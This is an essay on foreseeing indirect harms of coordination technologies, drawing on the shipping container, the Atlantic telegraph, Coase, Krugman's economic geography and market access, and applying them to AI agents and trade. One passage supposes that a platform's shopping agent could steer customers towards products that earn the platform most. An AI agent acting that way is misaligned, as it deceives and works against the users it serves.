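# Foreseeing AI harms outside the sector that deploys it: evidence from the container, the telegraph and other logistics revolutions

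## What a coordination technology is, and how its effects travel

The shipping container is a metal box of standard size that ships, trains and trucks can all carry, so goods can travel from a factory to a distant customer without being unpacked on the way. It is one of the best-documented examples of a coordination technology, meaning one that makes it cheaper or easier to move goods, send information, find partners or keep separate activities in step. The telegraph, the steamship and the railway are others, and artificial intelligence (AI) is partly one too. Such technologies can have large effects on people who never use them. The container, for example, made ships cheaper to load, which helped to put garment workers in Manhattan out of a job. For AI, the practical questions are which effects of this kind people could foresee, by what method, and whether the assessments that companies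 and governments write for AI systems can include them.

### The container

Container shipping began on 26 April 1956, when a crane in Newark, New Jersey, lifted 58 aluminium truck bodies aboard a converted tanker, the *Ideal-X*. Five days later the ship reached Houston, where 58 trucks were waiting, according to *The Box*, the economist Marc Levinson's history of the container. The idea came from Malcom McLean, who ran a North Carolina trucking business and wanted to avoid congested highways. He first planned to drive whole trailers onto ships, but removing the wheels saved space and let crews stack the boxes.

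Until then dockworkers had handled general cargo piece by piece, a method known as breakbulk. Goods waited in a waterfront warehouse for the ship. Longshoremen bundled them onto pallets, cranes lifted the pallets into the hold, and a second gang unbundled the goods and stowed each barrel, bag and coil of wire separately. At the destination, dockworkers reversed the process. A review of Levinson's book in The New York Review of Books cites one small ship that carried 5,015 tons of cargo in 194,582 separate items. A typical transatlantic cargo ship spent as much time in port as at sea.

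The largest share of the expense therefore arose in port. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) cites an American Association of Port Authorities estimate of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France, around 1960. Port costs made up 48.7% of the total and the ocean crossing only 24.4%. This is one estimate for one kind of cargo, but shipping seems to have been expensive more generally. Levinson said in an interview for BackStory's *Segment from In Plain Sight* that sending goods abroad in the 1950s often cost 10% or 20% of their value, or more.

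The container reduced several costs at once. Loading a ton of loose cargo onto a medium-sized ship cost $5.83 in 1956; loading a ton onto the *Ideal-X* cost 15.8 cents. Those figures cover loading alone. The consulting firm McKinsey later compared European shipping before and after containers arrived, and Bernhofen and colleagues collected its results:

| | Before containers (1965) | With containers (1970/71) |
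|---|---|---|
| Cargo handled by dock labour, per hour | 1.7 tons | 30 tons |
| Journey between Europe and Australia | 70 days | 34 days |
| Insurance on imports, Australia–Europe trade | £0.24 per ton | £0.04 per ton |
| Capital tied up in goods in transit, Hamburg–Sydney | £2 per ton | £1 per ton |
| European ports loading ships for Australia | 11 | 3 |

Faster transit also saved capital. Average cargo was worth about £60 a ton, so at an interest rate of 15% a year, spending 36 fewer days at sea and in port saved roughly 90 pence a ton. Interest is only part of the cost of delay. *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) cites an estimate that each day in transit is worth between 0.6% and 2.1% of the value of the goods. Even the lower figure is more than fourteen times the daily interest in McKinsey's calculation.

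Insurance became cheaper because a padlocked box is hard to steal from and because fewer people touched the goods; a container could eliminate as many as 12 handlings. Brooks and colleagues also cite an estimate that pilferage took about 25% of cargo in the breakbulk era and almost none afterwards. Insurers are unlikely to have charged just £0.24 on £60 of cargo if a quarter of it regularly disappeared, so the estimate may describe the goods thieves targeted most. Whisky was among the first products shippers put into containers.

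All of these savings depended on other changes besides the box. Shipboard winches could not lift a loaded container, and the first purpose-built container crane started work only in January 1959. It loaded a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, more than 40 times the average rate of a gang of longshoremen. Ports had to replace narrow piers with strengthened wharves, acres of paved storage and direct road and rail connections, and reach new agreements with their unions. Manhattan and Brooklyn had 283 working piers in the mid-1950s but no room for thousands of boxes, so the traffic moved to new terminals across the harbour in New Jersey.

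Shipping companies also used boxes of different sizes, so each could handle only its own. In 1961 the US Federal Maritime Board settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet and restricted construction subsidies to ships designed for them. The International Organization for Standardization adopted those lengths in 1964, but a full set of international standards, including the corner fittings by which cranes grip the box, took until 1970. Meanwhile, investors hesitated because a crane or a ship built for the wrong box might be worthless. In The New York Times' *The Container That Changed the World* (2006), Levinson said that "almost everybody who was concerned with containerization in any way" misjudged it at some point.

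For a decade the container therefore remained an American and mostly domestic technology. International service began in 1966, and adoption was then fast. Bernhofen and colleagues calculate that containers carried 20% of Britain's containerisable trade in 1967 and about 80% in 1973. Someone looking for effects of the *Ideal-X* on foreign trade would have seen none for ten years, and would then have had very little time to react.

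### Coordination costs and logistics revolutions

Coordination cost means everything people spend on linking activities done by different people or in different places. A department store that buys blouses abroad pays for freight, for the weeks its money is tied up in goods at sea, for finding a supplier, for agreeing on a specification in two languages and for checking that the supplier keeps to it. The term is broader than "transaction costs". Since Ronald Coase's 1937 article on the nature of the firm, economists have used that term for the expense of dealing through markets, which covers learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance.

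Historians use "logistics revolution" to mean a change in how firms accounted for these costs. The geographer Deborah Cowen (2014), in *The Deadly Life of Logistics*, dates this change to the 1960s. Until then, American managers had treated "physical distribution" as a minor department that sent finished goods to customers as cheaply as it could. They began to treat production and distribution as one flow, from raw material to the point of use, borrowing from military supply planning and systems analysis.

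The working tool was total cost analysis. Two consultants at Booz Allen Hamilton, Richard LeKashman and John Stolle, argued in 1965 that much of a company's real distribution cost was hidden in its budgets for purchasing, production and paperwork. Adding it up required computers, because even a simple distribution problem involved hundreds of figures that affected one another. With a total-cost model, a manager who used to look for the cheapest way to send a given tonnage from A to B could ask whether the goods should be made at A at all.

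Cowen's account matters for foresight because it adds a step that the history of the container leaves out. Cheap freight makes a distant factory possible, but somebody has to work out whether moving would save money and then decide to move. The container and the habit of making that calculation spread through American business in the same years.

The term also has an older and wider use. Andersson (1986) argues in *The Four Logistical Revolutions* that transport and information networks improve slowly, while production capacity at the places they connect can change quickly, and that at critical points the combination produces rapid structural change across whole regions. His sense covers earlier changes in trade, transport and information as well as the container. It also fits the container's history, in which ten quiet years of work on cranes and standards came before the sudden shift.

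### From the dock to the garment district

A hypothetical blouse workshop in 1950s Manhattan occupies a loft in an old building. Its costs are high, but suppliers, customers and the harbour are all close by. When shipping lines adopt containers, the cargo moves to New Jersey and the workshop loses the advantage of a nearby dock. Meanwhile a manufacturer in Malaysia gains market access, a measure of how much demand a place can reach, with each market discounted by the cost of reaching it. Levinson writes that Malaysian factories could deliver blouses to Macy's, the department store in Herald Square, more cheaply than the nearby lofts could, even after customs duties and delays. Macy's buyers therefore order from Malaysia, the Manhattan owner closes or moves out, and a sewing machinist loses her job. Wages and tariffs affected the same decision, so only measurement can show how many of New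 York's lost factories the container accounts for.

The deploying sector is the industry whose firms install and use the technology, here the shipping lines, ports and inland carriers. A direct effect is one on the users of a system or on the people it is used to make decisions about. The exporter's smaller freight bill is a direct effect, and so is the longshoreman's lost job, since the crane entered his workplace and took over his task. The effect on the machinist was indirect. She neither used the container nor was subject to the decisions of anyone who ran it, but it affected her through prices, relocation and the behaviour of other people.

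It is also a price-mediated effect, meaning an indirect effect that travels through changed prices, wages or demand. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and they dispute whether losses from ordinary competition count as harms. Other indirect effects need no change in prices. Customs officers can open only a small fraction of the boxes that pass through a large port, and Levinson points out that containers carry illegal drugs as efficiently as coffee makers. The people those drugs injure are as far from the shipping industry as the machinist was.

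Price-mediated effects can help and hurt the same person. Brooks and colleagues describe what theory predicts for residents near a container port. Goods become cheaper and more varied, so a given wage buys more. Local firms reach more customers and can pay more, but cheaper competitors from elsewhere push wages down. If the gains dominate, newcomers arrive and bid up the price of land, which offsets part of the gain. The machinist could also buy cheaper blouses after she lost her job, but few people would say that made up for losing it.

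An impact assessment is a structured account of the likely effects of a project or system, normally written before it goes ahead. Its assessment boundary is the rule, stated or implied, that determines which effects and people the assessor must consider. For McLean's venture in 1956, the obvious boundary would have covered the ships, docks and shippers, so the assessor would have considered the longshoreman but not the machinist.

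Whether a wider boundary would have helped depends on what a careful person could have known at the time. Retrospective technology assessment studies what an assessor could have foreseen about an old technology when it was new. Such a study needs to establish what the technology actually did, which is difficult. Levinson notes, for example, that nobody has figures for what it cost to send a thousand men's shirts from Bangkok to Geneva in 1955. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, historical events that changed conditions for some places or goods but not others, and compare the two groups. To calculate effects in advance, they use general-equilibrium models, in which all markets adjust to one another and a change in one alters prices and jobs in the rest.

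### AI as coordination and AI as labour

Much of what AI does is coordination in the sense defined above. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe in *The Coasean Singularity?* that transaction costs are often the cost of human labour, and that AI agents can do the tasks behind them at very low marginal cost. An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf with little supervision. It can request quotations from many suppliers at once, compare them, negotiate, book the work and check that it is done. A broker would charge for each of those steps, and a small buyer would often skip them.

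The same holds for trade between countries. The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) lists automated customs clearance, lower language barriers, better contract enforcement and a clearer view of supply chains. Sheng Lu Fashion's *2025 World Trade Report* (2025), a commentary on the WTO's findings for the clothing trade, adds freight planning and matching suppliers with buyers, and says apparel companies could use all of these. Computers already did some dispatching, which means deciding what goes where next. In a modern container terminal, software plans almost every movement before the ship arrives.

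Inside companies, the equivalent of a language barrier is the effort of getting teams, tools and data to work together. Choudary (2026), in *AI's Big Payoff Is Coordination, Not Automation*, calls this a "translation" cost and expects the largest gains from reducing it. Founding Fuel's *The Real Shifts Happening with AI* describes how his earlier book, *Reshuffle*, draws the parallel with the shipping container.

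The parallel is limited because AI also substitutes for labour. A system that transcribes a recording or answers a customer's complaint does a job that somebody was paid to do, and it can do this without making it cheaper to connect two places. WTO economists treat reductions in trade costs and the shift of tasks from workers to AI as separate inputs in their simulations. *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025) also lists lower trade costs separately from productivity gains and from the growth of trade in AI services.

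The same system can replace some workers and expose others to new competition. Machine translation replaces a translator, and it also lets a furniture maker in Poland sell to customers in Brazil whom she could not have written to before, taking sales from a Brazilian furniture maker who has never used the software. The container also had both effects, replacing longshoremen and exposing garment workers to competition. An assessor can more easily find the workers a system replaces than those it exposes to competition. To find people whom AI might replace, one can list the tasks it performs and look up who performs them now. Applied to the container, that procedure would have identified longshoremen but missed garment workers, because the container did none of their tasks.

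As a coordination technology, AI could move work towards larger companies or smaller ones. Two papers that both start from Coase point in opposite directions because they differ over whether coordination becomes cheaper within firms or between them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that agents will sharply reduce coordination costs within firms, which would let large companies hold more capabilities and enter more markets. *The Headless Firm* (2026) emphasises cheaper dealings between firms, which favour smaller companies that buy in what they used to do themselves, except where records and systems are too costly to move.

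## Economic theory: why a cheaper link can move work in either direction

### Work inside the firm and work bought outside

The disagreement over whether AI will favour large or small companies goes back to Coase (1937), who asked in *The Nature of the Firm* why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. He observed that a worker who moves from one department to another does so because a manager orders it, not because a price has changed. He explained the existence of firms by what economists now call transaction costs, which a buyer in a market bears again with each new contract. A buyer who needs a service over a long period also often cannot specify in advance exactly what she will want. Employment avoids many of these costs because the worker agrees once to follow instructions within certain limits.

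Managing people also has a cost, which tends to rise as a firm grows. Managers make more mistakes about where to use people and materials, particularly when the firm's activities are far apart or unlike one another. A firm therefore tends to expand until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as using the market. Coase measured a firm's size by the transactions it organises, so a company that outsources its bookkeeping becomes smaller in his sense even if its sales grow.

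A cheaper link can reduce both the cost of managing work inside a firm and the cost of using the market. Coase wrote in *The Nature of the Firm* that the telephone and the telegraph would tend to make firms larger, because they made it cheaper to manage people at a distance. But he added in a footnote that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using the market by more than it reduced the cost of managing.

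Suppose a manufacturer spends $8 when its own clerk checks a freight bill. An outside contractor would cost $10, including the cost of finding and supervising him. The telephone then cuts the clerk's cost to $6 and the contractor's to $5. Both methods are now cheaper, but the clerk loses the work. If her cost had fallen to $5 and the contractor's to $6, she would have kept it. Predicting what happens to her requires knowing which cost will end up lower, and knowing how a telephone works is not enough to tell.

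New technology can also move decisions up or down within a firm. In 2014 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen published *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, a study of American and European manufacturers. They separated technologies that help people find things out from technologies that help people talk to one another. Plant managers with planning software, and production workers with computer-aided design, tended to make more decisions themselves. In firms with internal data networks, which make it easier to refer a problem upwards, workers and plant managers tended to make fewer. The study concerns who makes decisions, not who has a job. An AI system can both inform and communicate, for example by answering a warehouse supervisor's question while giving head office a running account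 of her work.

### One firm, two regions and a falling freight rate

The location of work can also change in either direction when a link becomes cheaper. Suppose a firm sells 100 units a year in a rich region and 20 in a poor one. Running a plant costs 200 a year, wherever it is. Making a unit costs a further 10 in the rich region and 7 in the poor one, where wages are lower. Shipping a unit between the regions costs *t*. The firm can supply its customers in three ways:

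- With a plant in each region, it ships nothing and pays 2 × 200 + 100 × 10 + 20 × 7 = 1,540.
- With one plant in the rich region, it pays 200 + 120 × 10 + 20*t* = 1,400 + 20*t*.
- With one plant in the poor region, it pays 200 + 120 × 7 + 100*t* = 1,040 + 100*t*.

| Shipping cost per unit | Plant in each region | Rich region only | Poor region only | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,540 | 1,560 | 1,840 | Both |
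| 6 | 1,540 | 1,520 | 1,640 | Rich region |
| 4 | 1,540 | 1,480 | 1,440 | Poor region |

When shipping costs 8 a unit, the firm runs both plants. If the cost falls to 6, it closes the plant in the poor region. Supplying the 20 customers there from the rich region adds 60 in production costs and 120 in freight, but the firm saves the 200 it was spending on the second plant. If the cost falls further, to 4, the firm closes the plant in the rich region instead and makes all 120 units in the poor region, where wages are low. That move saves 360 in production costs and adds only 320 in freight.

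The firm changes where it produces at shipping costs of 7 and 4.5. Between those points, freight could fall by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, without any factory moving. A slightly larger fall, to below 4.5, would take work away from the rich region, even though a resident who had watched the poor region lose its plant might reasonably have concluded that cheap shipping was good for local jobs.

The firm's own savings are also a poor guide to the effects on other people. When the shipping cost falls from 8 to 6, the firm's total cost falls by 20, or just over 1%, but the poor region loses its only factory. Someone who looked only at the firm's savings could easily decide that the change was too small to need further study.

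The order of events depends on the costs assumed. If a plant costs 100 instead of 200, the poor region never loses its factory. The firm keeps both plants until shipping falls to 4 and then closes the one in the rich region. If instead a unit costs 9 to make in the poor region, the firm stays in the rich region until shipping falls below 1.5. A forecaster would therefore need fairly accurate figures for plant costs, wages and freight. Such figures may not exist even decades later, as Levinson found when he looked for 1955 figures on men's shirts.

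### Why industry gathers, and why it may leave again

In this example the sizes of the two markets and the gap in wages are assumptions. *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography* (Krugman, 1991) showed how such differences could arise between regions that start out the same. The paper's model has two regions, each with farmers, who cannot move, and factory workers, who can. Each factory has a fixed cost, so firms save money by making a product in one place. The model treats the cost of moving manufactured goods between regions as a loss of part of the cargo, a simplification economists call an "iceberg" cost.

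Suppose a few factory workers move from one region to the other. Firms in the larger region now have more customers nearby, which tends to raise wages there. Its residents also pay less for manufactured goods, since fewer have to be shipped in. Both changes attract more workers. But firms in the smaller region now face less competition for local farmers' business, which tends to raise wages there and draw workers back.

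When transport is expensive, the less crowded market can attract enough firms to keep the two regions alike. Cheaper transport, larger economies of scale or more spending on manufactured goods can instead draw firms and workers to the larger region. Each worker who arrives makes that region more attractive to the next, until manufacturing has concentrated there and the other region mostly supplies food. Krugman illustrates this with a "not entirely imaginary" history of the United States. In the early nineteenth century most Americans farmed, and small towns supplied nearby markets. Canals, railways and mass production later helped concentrate industry in a few regions.

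The model helps explain why such changes are hard to foresee. Near the threshold, a small fall in transport costs can have a very large effect. The region that gains may be the one that was slightly larger when costs crossed the threshold. Krugman adds that if people can move quickly, they might even choose the smaller region because they expect others to do the same. The model also has no timetable, so it would not have helped anyone in 1956 predict that the container would take ten years to reach international trade.

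Krugman's analysis also bears on whether effects that work through prices count as harms. In a perfectly competitive economy, he notes, they don't affect overall welfare. The usual reasoning is that a seller's loss from a lower price is a buyer's gain. But these effects do matter for welfare when firms have economies of scale and charge more than it costs to make one additional unit. If a Manhattan blouse workshop closes, for example, the button maker nearby loses the margin on its sales to the workshop, which it needed to cover its fixed costs. This is a real economic loss, so an assessor cannot dismiss an effect just because it works through prices. This argument concerns total welfare, however, and the machinist who loses her job is worse off even if other people gain more than she loses.

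Krugman and Venables (1995), in *Globalization and the Inequality of Nations*, adapted the model to trade between countries. Workers can no longer move between the two regions, North and South, and factories now buy parts from one another. A region with more factories is a better place to sell parts and a cheaper place to buy them, so industry gathers in one region when transport costs fall below a critical level. If manufacturing is a large enough part of the economy, real wages rise in that region and fall in the other.

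Since workers cannot follow the factories, the wage gap persists. As transport becomes cheaper still, being near customers and suppliers matters less, and low wages matter more. Some factories eventually move to the low-wage region. Its people gain, and people in the region that industrialised first may lose. The sequence is the same as in the example of the two plants, but here the wage gap results from the earlier concentration.

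In Krugman's 1991 model, factories do not move back out of the industrial region, because workers can move there and no lasting wage gap draws factories away. The same fall in freight costs could therefore have different effects within a country and between countries. A forecaster cannot tell which effect is likely from the design of a ship or a crane without also knowing whether people can move.

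The loss of Manhattan's garment work to Malaysia resembles the later stage of this model, but Krugman and Venables wrote that one should offer any single cause for changes on this scale "with tongue firmly in cheek". They thought it highly likely that other factors, such as new production technology, had mattered more than transport costs.

### Measuring market access

In both models, a factory's prospects depend on the customers it can reach and on the competitors who can reach them too. Market access combines these in one number. The following version extends to many places an expression from Krugman and Venables' condition for a firm to break even:

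MAᵢ = Σⱼ Eⱼ × (Pⱼ / tᵢⱼ)^(σ−1)

MAᵢ is the market access of place *i*, and Σⱼ means adding up over every market *j*, including the local one. The other terms are:

- Eⱼ is the amount that buyers in market *j* spend on manufactured goods.
- tᵢⱼ is the number of units a firm in *i* must send for one unit to reach *j*. It equals 1 if transport is free.
- Pⱼ is an index of the prices that buyers in *j* pay for manufactured goods. It is low where they have many cheap alternatives.
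- σ, which is greater than 1, measures how readily buyers switch to another product when one becomes more expensive.

For example, suppose that buyers spend 100 in a rich region and 20 in a poor one, that σ is 5 and that both price indices are 1. If a firm must ship 1.5 units between the regions for one to arrive, the rich market adds about 20 to the market access of a firm in the poor region, for a total of about 40. If better transport reduces the 1.5 units to 1.2, the rich market adds about 48 and the total rises to about 68.

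That is an increase of 72% for the poor region. The rich region's market access rises by only about 5%, because most of its customers were already close by. For the same reason, Brooks and colleagues expected container ports to bring faster population growth, in percentage terms, to cities that were small to begin with. Market access also affects wages. With 72% more of it, a firm could charge about 11% more and still sell enough to break even, so it could pay more for labour and parts. Firms in remote countries earn less on their sales and pay more for imported equipment, so they can afford only relatively low wages, as Redding explains in *Spatial Income Inequality*.

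The formula accounts for the garment worker's job loss through Pⱼ. When cheap Malaysian blouses reach Macy's, prices in New York fall, and a New York workshop loses market access even though it is no further from its customers than before. The calculation above kept prices fixed, so both regions appeared to gain. Economists use measures like this to estimate the effects of real transport links, but a measure based only on incomes and distances omits the new competition that eliminated the garment worker's job.

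### AI and trade between countries

Predictions from theories of AI and trade are also conditional. In *AI and International Trade*, Goldfarb and Trefler (2017) considered which countries would develop a large AI industry and expected size to be an advantage. A search engine with more users, for instance, collects more examples of rare queries, which helps it give better answers and attract still more users. Whether this benefits a particular country depends on how far the advantages spread.

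One of the models they discuss makes the point with a short equation:

qᵢ = Qᵃ × F(Lᵢ, Kᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the output of firm *i*, and F(Lᵢ, Kᵢ) is what the firm would produce from its own labour and capital without help from the industry's size. Q is the industry's total output, and *a*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much each firm benefits from that size. If Q is the industry's national output and *a* is 0.1, firms in a country with twice the output are about 7% more productive. This lead helps them sell more, which widens the lead, and their country can capture the whole world market. If Q is the industry's world output, firms in every country benefit equally, and a large domestic industry gives no such lead.

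The prediction that one country will dominate therefore fails if knowledge crosses borders easily. Goldfarb and Trefler found evidence both that it does and that it doesn't, and they left the question open. Researchers publish their algorithms and move between countries, and a study of memory chips in the 1980s found that the benefits of scale in that industry were entirely international. But AI specialists cluster in a few cities, and Uber opened an office in Toronto to hire one professor there.

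Goldfarb and Trefler also describe an effect on people outside the AI industry. In their simplest model, a country produces search engines and clothing. Scientists can work only on search engines, while production workers can work in either industry. If China restricts foreign search engines, its scientists gain, but its production workers can lose. Those workers include people who make clothes, who would not appear on a list of the people who build or use search engines.

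Baldwin and Forslid (2023), in *Globotics and Development*, looked instead at the work that digital technology allows people to do from another country. They predict that poorer countries will increasingly develop by exporting services, as India has, while automated factories move closer to their customers and employ few people. Their reasoning starts from a comparison of production costs in a high-wage North and a low-wage South:

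cost gap = θ × (1 − labour cost in the South / labour cost in the North)

The cost gap is the proportion by which production is cheaper in the South. θ is labour's share of total cost in the North. Both labour costs are per unit of output, so they allow for differences in productivity. Other inputs are assumed to cost the same everywhere. Northern customers buy from the South if the cost gap exceeds the cost of dealing at a distance, expressed in the same proportional terms.

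In a hypothetical case, labour makes up 80% of the cost of bookkeeping in the North, and labour for the same job costs 40% as much in the South. Bookkeeping therefore costs 48% less in the South (0.8 × 0.6). If working at a distance adds 60% of the Northern cost, clients keep using local bookkeepers. If translation software and video calls reduce that to 30%, a bookkeeper in Nairobi can take work from one in London.

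Baldwin and Forslid reach their optimistic conclusion by assuming that digital technology makes services much easier to trade but barely reduces the labour they need. They call this an extreme thought experiment. If AI instead takes over much of the bookkeeping and labour's share falls to 40%, the cost gap shrinks to 24%, less than the 30% cost of distance. The client then no longer has a reason to use Nairobi, and the work returns to London, where software does much of it.

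Baldwin and Forslid apply this second argument to factories and robots, not to services, but it follows from the same equation. Their assumption seems weakest for work such as transcription and customer service, much of which AI can do itself. In that case, the bookkeeper in Nairobi could gain clients when others use AI to coordinate work and lose them when others use AI to do the work, so whether she has a job would depend on systems she doesn't use.

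### AI agents and the boundary of the firm

Within a single country, AI agents could change what companies make themselves and what they buy. Shahidi and colleagues expect these shifts to be large as agents reduce transaction costs. They also expect better-informed buyers to push many markets closer to perfect competition. In both cases, they assume that agents are capable, understand what users want and act in users' interests.

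An agent provided by a shopping platform might not meet those conditions. It may work smoothly on the platform's own site but steer customers towards the products that earn the platform most. Sellers could also respond to well-informed agents by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues cite the internet as a precedent, since many economists expected it to eliminate price differences between sellers and it largely failed to do so. Lower search costs can even raise prices when products differ, because a buyer who finds exactly what she wants is less willing to accept a substitute.

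*An Economy of AI Agents* explains why AI agents could lead to larger firms. Human employees can share only some of what they know, and managers have to check that they do their work. Software agents can share information almost instantly, and developers could in principle design them not to shirk. The paper cites a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split. In the model, as it becomes cheaper to keep different skills within one company and different markets need more similar skills, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries.

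This is another threshold, so years of little change would not show that the prediction was wrong. The switch might never happen if AI reduces the cost of using markets by more than the cost of running a large organisation, as in Coase's footnote about the telephone. It would also be less likely if agents proved hard to control. Even if a few large firms emerged, the effect on customers would be uncertain, because a large firm may not have the power to raise prices.

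Some costs of outsourcing may not fall much. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) accepts that AI makes markets cheaper to use, but points out that somebody may still have to check an AI-supported decision, defend it and take responsibility for it. A bank might be able to buy a credit assessment cheaply from an outside chain of agents, but if it must answer to the regulator for the result, it may still prefer to keep the work, and the staff who do it, in house.

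Cheaper transactions can also harm outsiders without changing the boundaries of firms. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. Once AI can write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, each applicant has reason to send many more. Employers then have to spend more on screening and find it harder to pick out the right person. Someone who still writes her own letters may never get an interview, because hers are among thousands. This can happen even if no employer uses AI to judge her. The wage for the job hasn't changed either, so a model that tracked only prices and wages would not show the harm to her.

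## Natural experiments on trade: container, telegraph, steamship, railway and machine translation

Economists can't determine from theory alone whether cheaper transport or communication will help or hurt a given place, so they have tried to measure the effects of earlier cost reductions. Most of them began with trade. The container could put a Manhattan machinist out of work only by increasing the trade in clothes or changing where the clothes came from. Its effect on trade is hard to measure because tariffs fell and incomes rose in the same decades, so trade would have grown without it.

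### Two estimates for the container

Bernhofen and colleagues used trade data for 157 countries from 1962 to 1990, divided into about 500 product groups. They recorded the year in which each country first handled containers at a seaport or railway terminal, and treated two countries as linked by container once both had done so. They counted railways because landlocked Austria and Switzerland sent their containers by train to Rotterdam and Hamburg. By 1983, 122 of the countries had adopted the container, and the other 35 still had not in 1990.

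For the comparison by date, Bernhofen and colleagues set pairs of countries that had containers against pairs that did not yet have them. For the comparison by product, they tested whether trade between pairs that had containers grew faster in goods that fit into one. They decided which goods fit by using a list that the German engineers' society drew up in 1968. Rice and dried fish were suitable, for example, while assembled cars and heavy machinery were not.

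| Extra growth in trade | 22 rich countries | All 157 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison by date | 1,240% after 15 years | 900% after 15 years |
| Comparison by product | 17.4% within 5 years | 14.1%, arising 5 to 15 years after adoption |

An increase of 1,240% means trade was more than 13 times what it would otherwise have been. The average flow of a single product between two countries would grow from $2.5 million to $33.5 million. The increase from a free-trade agreement, estimated by the same method, is 68% after 15 years.

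The two comparisons give such different answers partly because they measure different things. When a country builds a container port, it may also lay new track to the docks, which helps a company that exports tractors. The comparison by date includes that benefit, but both kinds of goods share it, so the comparison by product measures only the additional gain for goods that fit in a container.

But the comparison by product also excludes growth from anything else that was increasing trade between the two countries at the time, such as an economic boom, while the comparison by date can include that growth in the container's effect. The gap between 17.4% and 1,240% therefore includes both real benefits of containerisation and growth with other causes, and these data do not show how much of the gap is due to each.

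Bernhofen and colleagues consider the comparison by product better evidence of cause. A country that expects its trade to grow has reason to buy cranes. In the full set of countries, trade between pairs that were about to adopt containers had already grown about 35% more over the previous five years than trade between other pairs. Among rich countries, the main test found no such difference, but in some variants of it, trade between future adopters had been growing more slowly than trade between other pairs.

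The rich countries also adopted the container at almost the same time. Four of the 22 did so in 1966, and all the others except Iceland followed between 1968 and 1971. The study measures trade roughly every five years. Six pairs of rich countries had containers in 1967, and by 1972 every pair did except those that include Iceland. That leaves very little to compare over 15 years, which is a reason to distrust the 1,240% estimate even though it passed the main test for earlier growth.

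The smaller estimate is uncertain too. The 1968 list misclassified some goods, at least by later standards, and technology also changed which goods would fit in a container. Bernhofen and colleagues used American shipping records from 2003 to find goods in the "unsuitable" group that often travelled by container. When they removed those goods, the estimated effect among rich countries after ten years rose from 17.4% to 85%. In that version, however, trade in containerisable goods seems to have been growing faster than trade in other goods before the containers arrived.

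Later writers have repeated the large figure without these cautions. Brooks and colleagues state that containerisation "caused international trade to grow by more than 1,000 percent" in the 15 years after 1966. This cannot be right for world trade as a whole, which grew only about sevenfold from all causes between the early 1960s and 1990. If the container alone had caused an elevenfold increase, trade would have shrunk without it. The original estimate is an average over flows of single products between two countries. Half of those flows were worth less than $78,000, and a flow that small can grow thirteenfold without much effect on the world total.

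### What freight rates leave out

Hummels (2007), in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization*, found that ocean freight cost not much less in the 2000s than in the 1950s, relative to the value of the goods. One would expect a much larger fall if the container had a large effect on trade. Other costs had risen, partly because oil prices jumped in the 1970s, and cancelled most of the gains from better technology. Air freight, by contrast, became about 90% cheaper.

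Bridgman, in *Market Entry and Trade Weighted Import Costs*, notes that measured trade costs fell too slowly to explain the growth of trade, given the usual estimates of how strongly buyers respond to prices. Scott Baier and Jeffrey Bergstrand had earlier concluded that tariff cuts did more than three times as much as cheaper transport to increase trade among rich countries between the late 1950s and the late 1980s. Bernhofen and colleagues doubt the transport data behind that result, which imply that Austria's transport costs rose over the period.

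Their main reply is that ocean freight rates cover only the carriage of goods from port to port, so they leave out the savings on theft, insurance and waiting. A shop that received its blouses sooner could order closer to the season, and would value this even if the freight bill stayed the same. Hummels himself suspected that the real gains might lie in service quality. His finding is therefore compatible with a large effect on trade. Freight rates also can't show what shipping would have cost without the container, because more expensive oil would have raised the cost of running the old ships too. Brooks and colleagues cite a study of Turkish exports in 2013 which found that using containers reduced variable shipping costs by 16% to 22%.

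Ganapati and Wong (2023), in *How Far Goods Travel*, estimated transport costs by dividing the world's total spending on transport by the amount of transport used, rather than using freight rates. Between 1965 and 2020, the cost of moving a ton one kilometre fell by 33% to 39%, and the cost of moving a dollar's worth of goods one kilometre fell by 48% to 62%. They give ranges because national accounts seldom separate domestic from international transport. The figures also cover aircraft and trucks, so the whole decline cannot be attributed to the container.

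Ganapati and Wong also found that the weight of goods traded, relative to world output, hardly changed over those 55 years, but the goods travelled about twice as far. For someone like the machinist, the longer distance may matter more than the total volume of trade, since a local producer can lose her customers to a distant one without the country importing any more by weight. An assessor who watched only freight rates or tonnage would have had little warning of such losses.

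### News across the Atlantic

The Atlantic telegraph provides a cleaner test of whether a technology can change trade without making transport cheaper. Until the summer of 1866, news crossed the ocean by ship, so a New York merchant deciding whether to send cotton to Liverpool relied on prices that were about ten working days old. On 28 July a cable cut the delay to little more than one working day, but the cotton still travelled by ship.

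Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, compared the year before the transatlantic telegraph cable with the year after it. She collected cotton prices, shipments and freight charges from New York and Liverpool newspapers, covering 604 working days. The newspapers also reported when each piece of foreign news arrived, so she could reconstruct what merchants knew on a given day.

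The average gap between New York and Liverpool prices fell by 35%, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound, and its variance fell by 93%. The New York Evening Post had predicted such an effect two days after the cable opened. Average daily exports from New York to Liverpool rose from about 460 bales to 632 and varied more from day to day.

After the cable, price gaps became steadier even though shipments became less steady. Suppose a peace treaty in Europe increases orders for cotton cloth. Without the cable, New York merchants keep shipping the usual amount until the news arrives, and Liverpool's mills bid up the price of the cotton already there. With the cable, merchants can send more the next day. Shipments then follow demand more closely, so they vary more and prices in the two cities stay closer together. Warehouses only partly make up for late news, because merchants need a higher price in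 Liverpool before it pays them to refill the stores.

Steinwender estimated the gain from the telegraph cable at 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of this came from sending cotton at better times and the rest from increased trade. Comparing freight rates before and after the cable would have missed this gain, because the price gap fell even after she subtracted freight and other transport costs.

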